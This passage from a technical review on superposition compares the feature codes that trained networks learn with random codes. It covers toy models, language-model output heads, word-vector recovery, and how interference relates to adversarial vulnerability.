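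Under weak superposition, most of the loss comes from the dropped features. The loss is roughly the sum of their frequencies times 4/3, the mean squared strength of an active feature. It therefore follows a power law in m only if the frequencies also follow a power law. If the frequencies' exponent α is above 1, the loss has an exponent of about α − 1.

Under strong superposition, the frequencies mattered much less. In larger models with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as proportional to 1/m^a:

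| How the frequencies fall with rank | Fitted exponent (a) |
|---|---|
| Exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| As a power law | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Linearly | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

Because of the geometry, a single active feature typically changes the scores of the others by about 1/√m. The bias that suppresses these false outputs must be the same size, and it causes an error of that size in the active feature's output. Either error, when squared, is proportional to 1/m.

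A random code would follow the same law, but the learned directions were not random. Among features whose directions were longer than 1, which were mostly the frequent ones, Liu and colleagues found an average squared overlap close to 1/m, as in a random code. For random unit vectors, squared overlaps have a variance of 2(m − 1)/(m²(m + 2)). In the trained models the variance was mostly smaller, meaning the overlaps were more even, and it was close to zero when the frequencies were nearly equal. The loss law therefore confirms random-vector theory's prediction about width, but it can't show whether a code is random.

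The prediction fails when feature frequencies are very unequal (large α). The exponent then rose above 1, to roughly 2(α − 1), because the frequent features took up more of the space and overlapped less.

The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the model's width m, while the loss falls only as 1/m. In the slides for the paper, Liu and colleagues explain that the two results answer different questions. The exponential count is the number of directions that fit when the permitted overlap is fixed. The loss law describes how quickly the error falls as the model gets wider, with the number of features held constant.

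### The output heads of language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same law in language models. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies its final activation vector by a matrix called the output head, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The vector's inner product with each row is that token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

They took the heads of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After scaling each row to length 1, they found that the average squared overlap between rows roughly followed 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. No row had shrunk to zero, so every token had a direction even though the tokens far outnumbered the dimensions.

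They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C/m^a + constant.

The fit used the same C and a for all models, but a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection, to allow for the unpredictability of language. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. A second estimate used published results for the Chinchilla models, in which loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35 and the number of parameters grows as m to the power 2.52. Multiplying these exponents gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

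The argument from overlaps to loss needs several assumptions about the heads, the first being that tokens are the features, so that n is the vocabulary size. Liu and colleagues call this mapping naive and suggest that language may contain more independent things than the vocabulary has tokens. The superposition hypothesis is also mainly about features inside the network, such as "mentions a dog", and the directions of these features need not resemble the rows of the head.

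The second assumption is that the final activation vector points along the row of the correct token, which in effect makes it a bundle with k = 1. The derivation starts from such a vector and expands the loss for small overlaps, which gives a term proportional to the squared overlaps. A real activation vector often has to support several plausible next tokens, and the derivation treats this as a small correction that does not depend on m.

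The third assumption concerns the rest of the network. Wider models are usually also deeper, so a fit on width alone may include improvements from depth. Liu and colleagues argue that width and depth should contribute similar amounts in a well-proportioned model. In their slides, they fit a separate term for each and get exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. This agrees better with the theory, but it doesn't show that overlaps in the head cause the width term.

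The overlap measurement is also a weak test of randomness. For 50,000 tokens in 2,000 dimensions, random vectors have an average overlap only 4% above the lowest possible, a difference far smaller than the scatter in the data. A code that left half of its m dimensions unused could have an average of 2/m, which also falls in proportion to 1/m. The measurement shows that the rows spread over more dimensions as models get wider, which is compatible with many arrangements.

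### A trained network that did not beat random codes

Frady and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds a better code for their sequence memory. The network had 1,000 neurons and a fixed random matrix that preserves lengths. It received symbols drawn independently and with equal probability from an alphabet of 27, and it had to name the symbol it had received a given number of steps earlier. After 500 symbols, they reset the state to zero.

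Training started with random symbol vectors and a random linear readout, and adjusted both to raise the probability assigned to the correct symbol. The network's accuracy rose until it matched the formula for random codes, then stopped improving. Training for too long lowered accuracy at sequence lengths where errors were common. Frady and colleagues conclude that typical learning algorithms do not raise capacity above that of random codes, about half a bit per neuron.

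The task explains much of this result. The symbols are equally frequent, so there is no reason to give one more space than another, and they are independent, so one symbol contains no information about the rest. The only way to improve the code is to reduce the overlaps. Each of the 27 symbols has a different vector at each position, so a full sequence of 500 symbols uses vectors from a set of 13,500 in 1,000 dimensions. By the formula above, a perfectly even code would reduce the average squared overlap by only about 7%.

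Shorter sequences use fewer vectors, and a linear readout could in principle separate them exactly for up to 37 positions, or 999 vectors. But a random code is wrong only about 0.3% of the time at that length, so there is almost nothing for training to correct. At 500 positions a random code is right about 30% of the time, but there are far too many vectors to separate exactly.

The fixed matrix also restricted the network. It preserves lengths, so every old symbol stays in the sum at full strength, even though the task requires recalling the symbol at only one position. A network that could train this matrix might learn to forget symbols it no longer needed. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that learning the vectors and a linear readout does not help when the data have no structure and the memory cannot forget, which is narrower than the conclusion Frady and colleagues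 draw.

### A threshold compared with a ReLU and a negative bias

For a random code, Edmonds compares a threshold of 1/2 with the toy model's ReLU and negative bias. If the interference is always below some ε smaller than 1/2, the threshold exactly recovers features that are 0 or 1. A ReLU with a bias of −2ε outputs zero for every inactive feature, but its output for an active one can be wrong by up to 3ε. A bias of −ε would also output zero for every inactive feature, with an error of at most 2ε for active ones.

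A threshold and a ReLU can pick out exactly the same features. In the earlier example with 20 active symbols out of 10,000 and 2,000 dimensions, a ReLU with a bias of −1/2 outputs a positive value whenever the score exceeds 1/2. The outputs of the active features average 0.5 instead of 1. Multiplying every direction by √2 and doubling the bias doubles all the outputs, restoring the average to 1. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses this rescaling to connect its results on detecting features with models trained to reconstruct them. The interference doubles too, so the outputs of active features have a standard deviation of 0.2, while a threshold would return exactly 1.

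Rescaling works less well if features vary in strength. Suppose the bias lowers every active output by c. Longer directions raise the outputs in proportion to their strength, so strong features come out too high and weak ones too low. For small c, the best rescaling leaves an average squared error of

c² × Var(v)/E[v²],

where v is the strength of an active feature. If every active feature has the same strength, this is zero, and only the interference remains. For strengths spread uniformly between 0 and 2, it is c²/4. A threshold would do worse here because it discards the strengths altogether.

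The best bias is also smaller for reconstruction than for detection. To reject all the inactive features, a threshold must lie about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above their mean score, or about 4.3 for n = 10,000 features. A few small false outputs add little to the squared error of a reconstruction, so the best bias there is nearer √(2 ln(n/k)) standard deviations. With k = 20 active features, this is about 3.5, and roughly two inactive features have positive outputs.

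### The width at which every feature gets a direction

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, weight decay largely determined how many features the model stored. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, examines how this number depends on the width when a model minimises its reconstruction error. It mostly uses 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on average.

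In narrow models, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Directions in one group had lengths of order 1, and those in the other had lengths close to zero. As the models got wider, the first group grew until it included every feature. It always had more than m members, so even the narrow models had superposition.

The bias calculation explains why there is a critical width. The interference on a score has variance kE[v²]/m, so the best bias is about −c, with c² = 2 ln(n/k) × kE[v²]/m. Applying the formula for the remaining error to each of the k active features gives a total squared error of about

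A = 2 Var(v) × (k²/m) ln(n/k).

Guo and colleagues derive the same expression, averaged over features. Leaving a feature out adds its mean squared strength to the loss whenever it is active, so a model that stores nothing has a total loss of B = kE[v²].

Now suppose the model stores a fraction x of the features. Only those features suffer interference, and only those cause it, so their error is x²A. The dropped features cost (1 − x)B. The sum is smallest at x = B/(2A), unless this exceeds 1, in which case the model should store everything. Storing everything becomes the best choice once A falls to B/2, which happens at

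m ≈ 4k ln(n/k) × Var(v)/E[v²].

For strengths between 0 and 2, this is k ln(n/k), or about 265 dimensions for 50 active features out of 10,000. The figure is rough because the error formula assumes that m is much larger than k.

Guo and colleagues made more precise predictions by numerical optimisation. They treated the interference as normally distributed, gave the stored directions the least possible average squared overlap, and searched for the best length, bias and number of stored features. The predictions agreed well with the trained models' loss and the number of features they stored. Above the critical width, the predicted loss was slightly too high. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the models' finite size and report that the gap disappears when many features are active but far more are inactive.

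This is the closest agreement between trained models and random-vector theory. A calculation that ignores how the directions are arranged, apart from their average overlap, predicts how much a model stores and how well. The critical width is also of the same order as the width needed to read a typical bundle with a threshold. Below the critical width, a VSA that keeps all its symbols gives unreliable readouts, while a trained model drops some features and reads the rest more accurately.

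The two studies differ on how the loss depends on k. Guo and colleagues find that it grows roughly with k² above the critical width, as the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues found that it was proportional to k, but they used unequal feature frequencies, controlled the weight decay and never had more than about 7.5 active features on average. When Guo and colleagues use unequal frequencies, their models store the frequent features first, need more width to store all the features and have a lower loss.

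### What the toy-model theorem assumes

The appendix of *Toy Models of Superposition* contains a theorem with the same expression. Suppose a toy model reconstructs every list of at most k active features with a sufficiently small error, and its encoding matrix has the restricted isometry property of order k. Then m must be at least of order k log(n/k). The proof turns the model into a compressed-sensing procedure:

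1. Run the model on the input and keep only the k largest outputs. If the error is small enough, these are the active features.
2. Among all lists that produce the same activation vector h, find the one closest to these outputs. This is the original list.
3. By a theorem of Do Ba, Indyk, Price and Woodruff, a procedure that recovers sparse lists this reliably from such a matrix needs at least order k log(n/k) dimensions.

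Trained toy models often violate restricted isometry, which requires h to be about as long as the list of strengths. If two unit directions overlap by c and both features have strength 1, the squared length of their sum is 2 + 2c, while that of the list is 2. The distortion δ is therefore at least |c|, which is 0.81 for two features in a pentagon with an overlap of −0.81. An antipodal pair maps to zero, so δ is at least 1 and the property fails completely.

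The antipodal pair also violates the other assumption, because the model outputs zero for both features when they are active together. The theorem therefore does not apply to the codes the paper is best known for. It requires small errors on all inputs, but those codes keep errors small on common inputs by allowing large errors on rare ones.

Restricted isometry implies the conclusion without any reference to the model. For some constant c, there are roughly (n/k)^(ck) lists, each with at most k/2 active features, that all lie far apart. Restricted isometry keeps their images apart and within a ball of fixed size. The number of such points that fit in an m-dimensional ball is at most exponential in m, so m must be at least of order k log(n/k).

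A counting argument gives a similar bound and does cover antipodal pairs. Specifying which k of n features are active takes about k log₂(en/k) bits. If a readout can extract at most B bits from each dimension, a model that identifies typical sets correctly needs at least k log₂(en/k)/B dimensions. Edmonds gives a version in which each dimension holds one bit. With 20 of 10,000 features active, the bound is then at least about 200 dimensions. The argument only works if noise or limited precision bounds B, because a noiseless real number could hold unlimited information.

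The number of features n can grow exponentially with m only if k is fixed, but in the toy model k = pn, which grows with n. Elhage and colleagues point out that the bound then becomes m of order np log(1/p), so n can grow only in proportion to m. Ignoring constants, this allows about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time. A wider network can store exponentially more features only if the additional ones are so rare that the number active at once barely increases.

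## Why does learned superposition depart from random superposition?

A designer draws a random code without looking at the data or the readout, whereas gradient descent adjusts every direction to both. A learned code can therefore exploit the fact that a ReLU discards negative scores, that some features are more frequent or important than others, and that features of real data tend to occur together. It can also avoid the large accidental overlaps that small random codes contain. However, a code that fits the usual inputs can fail on unusual ones.

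### Negative overlaps

In a random code, positive and negative overlaps are equally common. A ReLU removes the false outputs that negative overlaps would cause, so training favours opposed directions, such as the antipodal pairs in the toy models.

When there are many features, their overlaps can be only slightly negative on average. The squared length of the sum of n unit directions is n plus the sum of all the overlaps. It cannot be negative, so the average overlap is at least −1/(n − 1). For 10,000 features this bound is −0.0001, while overlaps in 2,000 dimensions typically have a size of about 0.022. Also, m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions if no two overlap positively. Antipodal pairs along m perpendicular axes reach this maximum, which helps explain why the models with 400 features and 30 dimensions stored about 60 features over such a wide range of sparsity.

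Beyond 2m features, opposed directions still help, but by a fixed amount. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1 and the readout has a ReLU but no bias. The table gives the total squared false output over the other features for three kinds of code with unit-length directions.

| Features per dimension (n/m) | Random code | Tight frame, signs balanced | Tight frame of antipodal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
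| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.5 | 49 |

The ReLU removes half of the squared interference from a random code without any training. Spreading the directions evenly lowers the remaining error by 0.5, and arranging them in opposed pairs lowers it by another 0.5. Together these two reductions eliminate the error at two features per dimension but hardly matter at a hundred. A negative bias lowers the error in every case, and it accounts for most of the reduction when there are many features per dimension.

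A VSA designer could also store one symbol as v and another as −v, but the two vectors would cancel in any set containing both symbols. Training can still produce this arrangement if the two rarely occur together in the data.

The advantage also depends on features being non-negative. If strengths were symmetric around zero, the readout would have to output negative values too, and reversing a feature's direction would change nothing.

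### Frequent and important features

A random code gives every feature the same length and, on average, the same overlap with other features. This is wasteful if some features are active much more often than others, because frequent features cause most of the interference.

A short calculation shows when a feature should have its own dimension. With k features of strength 1 active on average, the interference in a random code has a variance of about k/m. Suppose we take a feature that is active with probability q and give it a private dimension, perpendicular to everything else. The remaining features then share m − 1 dimensions, with k − q of them active on average. Their interference falls if

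(k − q)/(m − 1) < k/m, which is the same as q > k/m.

In the running example, with 20 of 10,000 features active and 2,000 dimensions, giving a feature a private dimension reduces interference on the other features if that feature is active on more than 1% of inputs. Suppose 100 of the features are active 10% of the time and the other 9,900 about 0.1% of the time, so that each group contributes 10 of the 20 active features. If each of the 100 frequent features gets a private dimension, the standard deviation of the interference on the rest falls from 0.1 to about 0.073, and the frequent features have no interference. Alternatively, the width could be reduced from 2,000 dimensions to 1,100 while keeping the interference on the rest at 0.1.

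This rule covers only the benefit to the other features. A private dimension also makes the feature itself easier to read, so it can be worthwhile for an important feature even if that feature is rarer. Dropping a feature, as the toy models do with rare or unimportant ones, removes its interference without using up a dimension.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested which features a network reads back when the features are words in real text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes how they trained the toy model's autoencoder, with its tied readout, bias and ReLU, on lists of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding stop-words such as "the" and prepositions. For each input, they merged 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and set a word's strength to 1 if it appeared anywhere in them. This gave about 1.62 million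 training inputs and 180,000 for validation. The word frequencies and correlations are realistic, and the true features are known.

In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words with at least half of their variance explained. Another 4,073 words reached this threshold only with a nonlinear readout. The remaining 5,400 or so, more than half the vocabulary, apparently did not reach it with either readout. In a random code, recovery would not have depended on word frequency in this way.

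### Small codes

*Toy Models of Superposition* includes a model with 80 features and 20 dimensions, which is small enough for a random code to waste a noticeable share of the space. For random directions of length 1, the squared overlap with each of the other n − 1 features averages 1/m, so the dimensionality of a feature is about

D = 1/(1 + (n − 1)/m) = m/(m + n − 1).

For these numbers, D is 20/99, or about 0.20. The 80 features together use 16.2 of the 20 dimensions. The actual values of D are mostly between 0.18 and 0.23.

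Training can use the remaining 3.8 dimensions in different ways. A tight frame of all 80 features gives each a dimensionality of 0.25, for a total of 20. Twenty perpendicular antipodal pairs also total 20, but they give 40 features a dimensionality of 1/2 each and drop the other 40. Since the totals are equal, we need to know how often the features are active to decide which code is better.

The next table compares the expected squared error of antipodal pairs and a random code for equally important features with strengths between 0 and 1. The random code's figures are estimates that assume normally distributed interference and a similar bias and length for all features.

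| Code for 80 features in 20 dimensions | Total dimensionality | Error if p = 0.1 | Error if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code, all 80 stored | 16.2 | about 1.6 | about 0.09 |
| 20 antipodal pairs, 40 features dropped | 20 | 1.30 | 0.13 |
| Nothing stored, outputs set to the average | 0 | 2.47 | 0.26 |

When eight features are active on average, the random code has so much interference that it is better to store half the features well, as antipodal pairs do. When fewer than one is active on average, dropping half the features causes more error than the interference does, so the random code works better than the pairs even though it is untrained. This agrees with the trained models, which move beyond antipodal pairs when features become sparse enough.

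A random code for n features in m dimensions leaves a share (m − 1)/(m + n − 1) of the space unused. This share falls as features are added, from 19% for 80 features in 20 dimensions to 7% for 400 features in 30 dimensions and about 1% for a hundred features per dimension. Random directions also overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. The largest overlap among 80 random directions in 20 dimensions is about 0.7, compared with 0.125 for the earlier code of 10,000 directions in 2,000 dimensions, so training has much more overlap to reduce in the small code.

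### Features that occur together

The calculations so far assume that features are independent. If they are not, the best sign of an overlap depends on whether the two features occur together. Take two features in one dimension, each active with probability p and with strengths between 0 and 1. A random code gives each the direction +1 or −1, so chance decides whether they are opposed or share a direction. If they share one, the best readout for features that always occur together reports half of the sum, which is their average strength, for both. The total expected squared errors are:

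| Code | Independent | Always active together | Never active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed directions | p²/3 | p/3 | 0 |
| Shared direction | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 | p/3 |

Opposed directions work best for features that never occur together, and nearly as well for sparse independent ones. For features that always occur together, sharing a direction gives a quarter of the error. Interference then helps the readout, because one feature being active is evidence that the other is too.

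Elhage and colleagues tested this in toy models with two kinds of feature sets. In a correlated set, all the features are active on the same inputs, but with different strengths. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature can be active at a time. They report that the model puts correlated features in perpendicular directions if there is enough room. With less room, it places them close together, since positive interference between them does less harm than negative interference. With still less, it merges them into a single direction and represents only their sum. It puts anticorrelated features in opposite directions when possible.

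In one experiment, six features formed three correlated pairs and had to share a plane. When the features were very sparse, their directions pointed to the corners of a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, the members of each pair moved together and merged, until the model behaved like principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. In a larger model with two correlated sets of features, those within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the features as a whole were in superposition. If this held in language models, the features active in one kind of text might barely interfere with each other.

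Ivanov and colleagues draw a related distinction between two reasons for features to share dimensions. Features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" almost never appear together, so a network can save space by letting them share dimensions. The days of the week may share dimensions because the network uses the relationships between them. Random codes contain either kind of sharing only by accident.

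### Interference that helps reconstruction

With many correlated features, each can contribute a little to the readout of all the others. Prieto and colleagues start from a linear autoencoder, whose best solution is known to be PCA. The matrix WᵀW then projects the features onto the m directions of greatest variance. If the features, measured from their averages, vary only within those m directions, the readout is exact and the interference on feature i equals

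(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ.

The interference is a fixed multiple of the signal and supplies the part of the readout that the feature's own short direction doesn't. For example, suppose the twelve month names vary only within a plane and all play the same role. The squared lengths |wᵢ|² must add up to 2, the number of dimensions, so each is 1/6. Each month then supplies a sixth of its own readout, and the other eleven supply the rest.

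Real data do not fit exactly into m dimensions, so part of the interference remains noise. A ReLU with a negative bias can filter out some of this noise. Prieto and colleagues therefore expect the same model to use some interference constructively and filter some out, with narrow layers and weight decay favouring constructive use. Filtering needs directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about n, compared with only m for the PCA solution. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the weight decay penalty is therefore about ten times larger for filtering.

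The first test used twelve synthetic features whose correlations matched those of points around a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model learned much the same circular pattern as the linear one. Between six and ten dimensions, it switched to antipodal pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

The Wikipedia models showed several similar effects:

- With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters faded as the width grew to 800 dimensions and reappeared with weight decay.
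- Month names that are close in the calendar co-occur more often in the text. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, their directions formed a circle in calendar order, just as the raw data did.
- "December" raised the score of "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled, so a passage listing every month didn't produce a false "Christmas".
- For the word "Beatles", the readout explained more than half of the variance in the validation data but produced almost nothing when "Beatles" was the only active word. The other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the validation inputs that contained it.

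The last result is the clearest evidence that interference can help. If it were only noise, a word would be easiest to read when it was alone. The clusters are weaker evidence, since Prieto and colleagues displayed them with UMAP, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. They also found such clusters among words whose readout explained less than 30% of the variance. A direction near related words can therefore be the model's best prediction from context, without indicating whether the word itself was present.

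A linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the month names, and no two months were exactly perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues conclude that the months are in "linear superposition", but their definition counts any nonzero overlap. A linear readout would also work well for frequent words that each had a dimension almost to themselves. The circular arrangement of the learned directions is better evidence that the months shared dimensions.

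The toy models tended to keep correlated features perpendicular only when there was enough room, so these findings do not conflict with that result. In the Wikipedia models too, the months became nearly perpendicular as the width grew, although the Roman numerals from one to ten still formed an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues also replicated the clusters on a second collection of web text, where the days of the week formed a circle. They found both clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer trained to list the words it had read so far. This transformer is still very different from a language model, because its task itself rewards storing sets of words.

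A trained network's code can also be non-random because the network computes with it, even without correlations in the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained one network on addition modulo 113 and another on the relative positions of 1,000 American cities. No pair of numbers or cities occurred more than once, so there was no co-occurrence to exploit. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and a linear probe on the second recovered a map that placed unseen cities correctly. The computations required the sine and cosine of an angle, or a city's coordinates. Accuracy stayed above 93% on both tasks when the researchers kept only the dimensions with these quantities and replaced the rest with averages, but it fell to 3% and 22% when they removed those dimensions instead.

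### Trained word vectors against random ones

A direct comparison between trained and random codes predates the toy models. In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* (2018), Arora, Khodak and colleagues added up the vectors of the words in a document and tried to recover the words from the sum. This is bundling with a vocabulary as the codebook, except that a word is counted each time it occurs. They compared random ±1 vectors with word vectors trained on Amazon product reviews, in 50 to 1,600 dimensions, and decoded the sums with basis pursuit. The documents were film reviews from two standard collections, one with short texts and one with texts more than ten times as long.

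The trained vectors needed about half as many dimensions as the random ones for nearly perfect recovery. This surprised the researchers because training gives related words similar vectors, which violates both low coherence and restricted isometry. In 200 dimensions, the trained vectors did better than random ones on real documents but worse on collections of words picked at random.

Their explanation uses a version of basis pursuit that allows only non-negative counts. Suppose a vector u has an inner product of 1 with every word in the document and less than 1 with every other word in the vocabulary.

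1. Let f be the true list of counts, so that h = Wf. Then u · h is the sum of the counts in f.
2. Take any other non-negative list f′ that produces the same h. Now u · h is the sum of f′ⱼ(u · wⱼ), which is smaller than the sum of the counts in f′ if f′ includes any word from outside the document.
3. Every list with an outside word therefore has a larger total than f. Since basis pursuit looks for the smallest total, it returns only words from the document. It also finds the right counts if the vectors of those words are linearly independent.

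Such a u exists if a hyperplane can separate the vectors of the document's words from those of the rest of the vocabulary, which is easier when words that occur together have similar vectors. Arora and colleagues tested the condition on 500 sampled documents from each collection and found that trained vectors met it more often than random ones. They present this as a partial explanation because they have no proof that training produces such vectors.

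*Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (2018) reports an even larger effect for related words. Sparse decoding could recover about 20 words from a sum of trained vectors in the general case, but more than 90 when the words came from the nearest neighbours of a single word, with the same vocabulary size and number of dimensions. A tied readout would most easily confuse neighbouring words, but a single cut can separate the whole neighbourhood from the other words.

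The advantage depends on the decoder. Arora and colleagues also tried a greedy method that starts by choosing the word with the largest inner product with the sum, as a tied readout would. It did poorly with trained vectors. A non-negative version worked almost as well as basis pursuit for one kind of trained vector but badly for another. These results give no reason to expect that a single layer of a network could exploit the advantage with arbitrary word vectors. The autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues could use correlations with a one-step readout because training had fitted their directions to that readout.

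### The price of fitting the usual inputs

The reversal on random word collections is the best evidence that a learned code does better on some sets by doing worse on others. It tends to fail on combinations that were rare in its training data, whereas the sets on which a random code fails, as shown in the earlier calculations, are unrelated to meaning.

In the Wikipedia models, some words are reconstructed poorly outside their usual context. When "Christmas" is the only active word, its output is 0.2 instead of the target of 1. The outputs for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are close to zero when each word appears alone. Context made the unit "mbar", for millibars, easier to read in every validation input that contained it, but the model could not reconstruct it in an unusual context. The negative bias is partly responsible. It must be strong enough to keep "Beatles" at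 zero when related words appear without it, so it also suppresses the word when it appears alone. More frequent words are suppressed less. "Christmas", for example, has a long vector and gets a positive output even in unrelated passages.

Research on adversarial examples concerns a more extreme kind of unusual input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to cause an error. If an attacker may change the toy model's list of strengths by a vector of length η, the most effective way to change the score of feature i is to adjust every feature in proportion to its overlap with feature i. For directions of length 1, this can change the score by up to

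η √(1/Dᵢ),

where Dᵢ is the dimensionality of the feature. The squared change is therefore η²/Dᵢ, compared with η² for a feature with its own dimension.

Elhage and colleagues measured this by attacking toy models with input changes up to a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, as the formula predicts. Training the models against such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as long as the input.

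This experiment, however, compares superposition with no superposition, so it does not show that fitting a code to its data makes it easier to attack than a random code. Any overlapping code has this weakness. For 80 features in 20 dimensions, 1/D is 4.95 in a random code and 4 in a tight frame, so the random code is slightly easier to attack.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extends the argument beyond toy models. A learned bias can suppress interference only if the total stays within the usual range, and an attacker can push it out of that range by making many small overlaps add up. The paper adds that compressed sensing guarantees recovery only for random inputs, not adversarial ones. That is true of the tied readout's k log n law, but restricted isometry guarantees recovery of every sparse list when the decoder is basis pursuit. This guarantee doesn't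 cover the attack, because small changes to many features produce a list that is no longer sparse. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects attacks to interference, using public datasets and synthetic toy models.

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, training against those attacks should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this in trained networks, using the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations to estimate how many neurons a network would need to represent its features without interference. Adversarial training lowered this estimate when the task was demanding for the network's size, but could raise it when the network had capacity to spare. This contradicts a simple trade-off between robustness and superposition, though interference may still contribute to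 vulnerability. The estimate also depends on how well the sparse autoencoder captures the network's features.

Learned codes may differ from random ones in whether attacks transfer between them. Two random codes drawn independently have different overlaps, so an attack designed for one should be no more effective against the other than an arbitrary change. Two networks trained on the same data may arrange their features similarly because the same features are correlated in both, which would make them vulnerable to the same attacks. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this could explain why adversarial examples often transfer between models, but they hesitate to attribute adversarial examples in practice to superposition because there are other compelling explanations.

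## How close to random are the codes measured in trained networks?

The sets of directions that researchers have measured in language models are close to random in their average interference. With its best linear readout, each set causes 0.5% to 20% more squared interference than a random code of the same size. But codes with the same average interference can be arranged very differently. Some small networks match random codes almost exactly on this measure, although their directions follow a regular pattern that would hardly ever arise by chance. The evidence from language models is also less direct, because it comes mostly from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose directions may not be the network's own.

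### Leverage

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó measure the interference that remains when every feature has the best possible linear probe. The probe for feature i is a vector b with b · wᵢ = 1, so it reports the feature at the right strength. Its interference is the sum of its squared responses to the other n − 1 directions. The least possible interference depends on one number, the feature's leverage:

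hᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ, with F = WWᵀ.

This quantity appeared earlier as the upper limit on a feature's dimensionality. A feature with a leverage of 1 has a dimension to itself. If the leverage is low, small amounts of the other directions can add up to wᵢ. The link to interference takes three steps:

1. A probe's squared responses to all n directions add up to bᵀFb.
2. Among probes with b · wᵢ = 1, this sum is smallest for b = F⁻¹wᵢ/hᵢ, where it equals 1/hᵢ. The feature itself contributes 1, so the interference is 1/hᵢ − 1.
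3. The leverages add up to m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of all 1/hᵢ is at least n²/m, so the total interference is at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

This floor is the same total that gave the Welch bound. Dividing a code's interference by it gives

ratio = (Σ 1/hᵢ − n) / (n(n − m)/m),

which is 1 if every feature has a leverage of m/n and larger otherwise. The ratio therefore measures only how unevenly the features share the dimensions. For example, take the triangle and the perpendicular antipodal pair from the toy models, with five features in three dimensions. The leverages are 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair. The total interference is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5, the floor is 3.33, and the ratio is 1.05.

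A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a code is useful. Borobia and colleagues describe a code that repeats the same set of perpendicular directions several times. All its leverages are equal, so its ratio is exactly 1, but no readout can distinguish a feature from its duplicates. Stretching the activation space also leaves leverage unchanged. Stretching along one axis brings the directions closer together, but the best probes undo this, so a code can have a ratio near 1 and still cause heavy interference in a tied readout.

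Random codes have ratios close to 1. When n is much larger than m, F is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, so all directions of length 1 have nearly the same leverage. Borobia and colleagues drew one random code for each of the seven matrix shapes in their study of released models and found ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. This is compatible with the earlier result that a random code with n = 2m has twice the least possible squared overlap, because that result assumed a tied readout. Borobia and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.0 for 256 random directions in 128 dimensions with a tied readout, but only 1.01 for 200 directions in 100 dimensions with the best readout. A trained code's ratio near 1 is therefore evidence that training found an efficient arrangement only if the code does better than a random code of the same shape.

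### How the training loss changes the code

Small networks allow a cleaner comparison than language models, because researchers know the small networks' features. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with one layer of 50 ReLU neurons and a linear readout to output the ReLU of each of its 100 inputs. Each input is zero with probability 0.98 and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. The code is the 50 × 100 matrix of weights from the inputs to the neurons.

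Braun and colleagues introduced this task in 2025 with an extra connection that bypassed the neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the network's good results came from that connection, not from superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the connection. When they minimised the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions perfectly and did not compute the rest. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

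A higher exponent penalises large errors more. An error of 1 in one output and errors of 1/4 in sixteen outputs have the same total squared error, but with the fourth power, the single large error counts sixteen times as much as the small ones combined. Ignoring a feature produces rare large errors, while sharing neurons produces many small ones. In this task, ignoring features gives lower squared error. Borobia and colleagues trained five networks of this size on each loss, with half as many active inputs, and the fourth-power networks had 43% more squared error than those trained to minimise it.

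The toy models of Elhage and colleagues also minimised squared error, yet they stored more features than dimensions. Their ReLU came after the readout and could remove small false outputs. Here the readout is the last step, so any interference in it stays in the output. Whether training leads to superposition therefore depends on the loss and on where the nonlinearity is. Language model training minimises neither of these losses.

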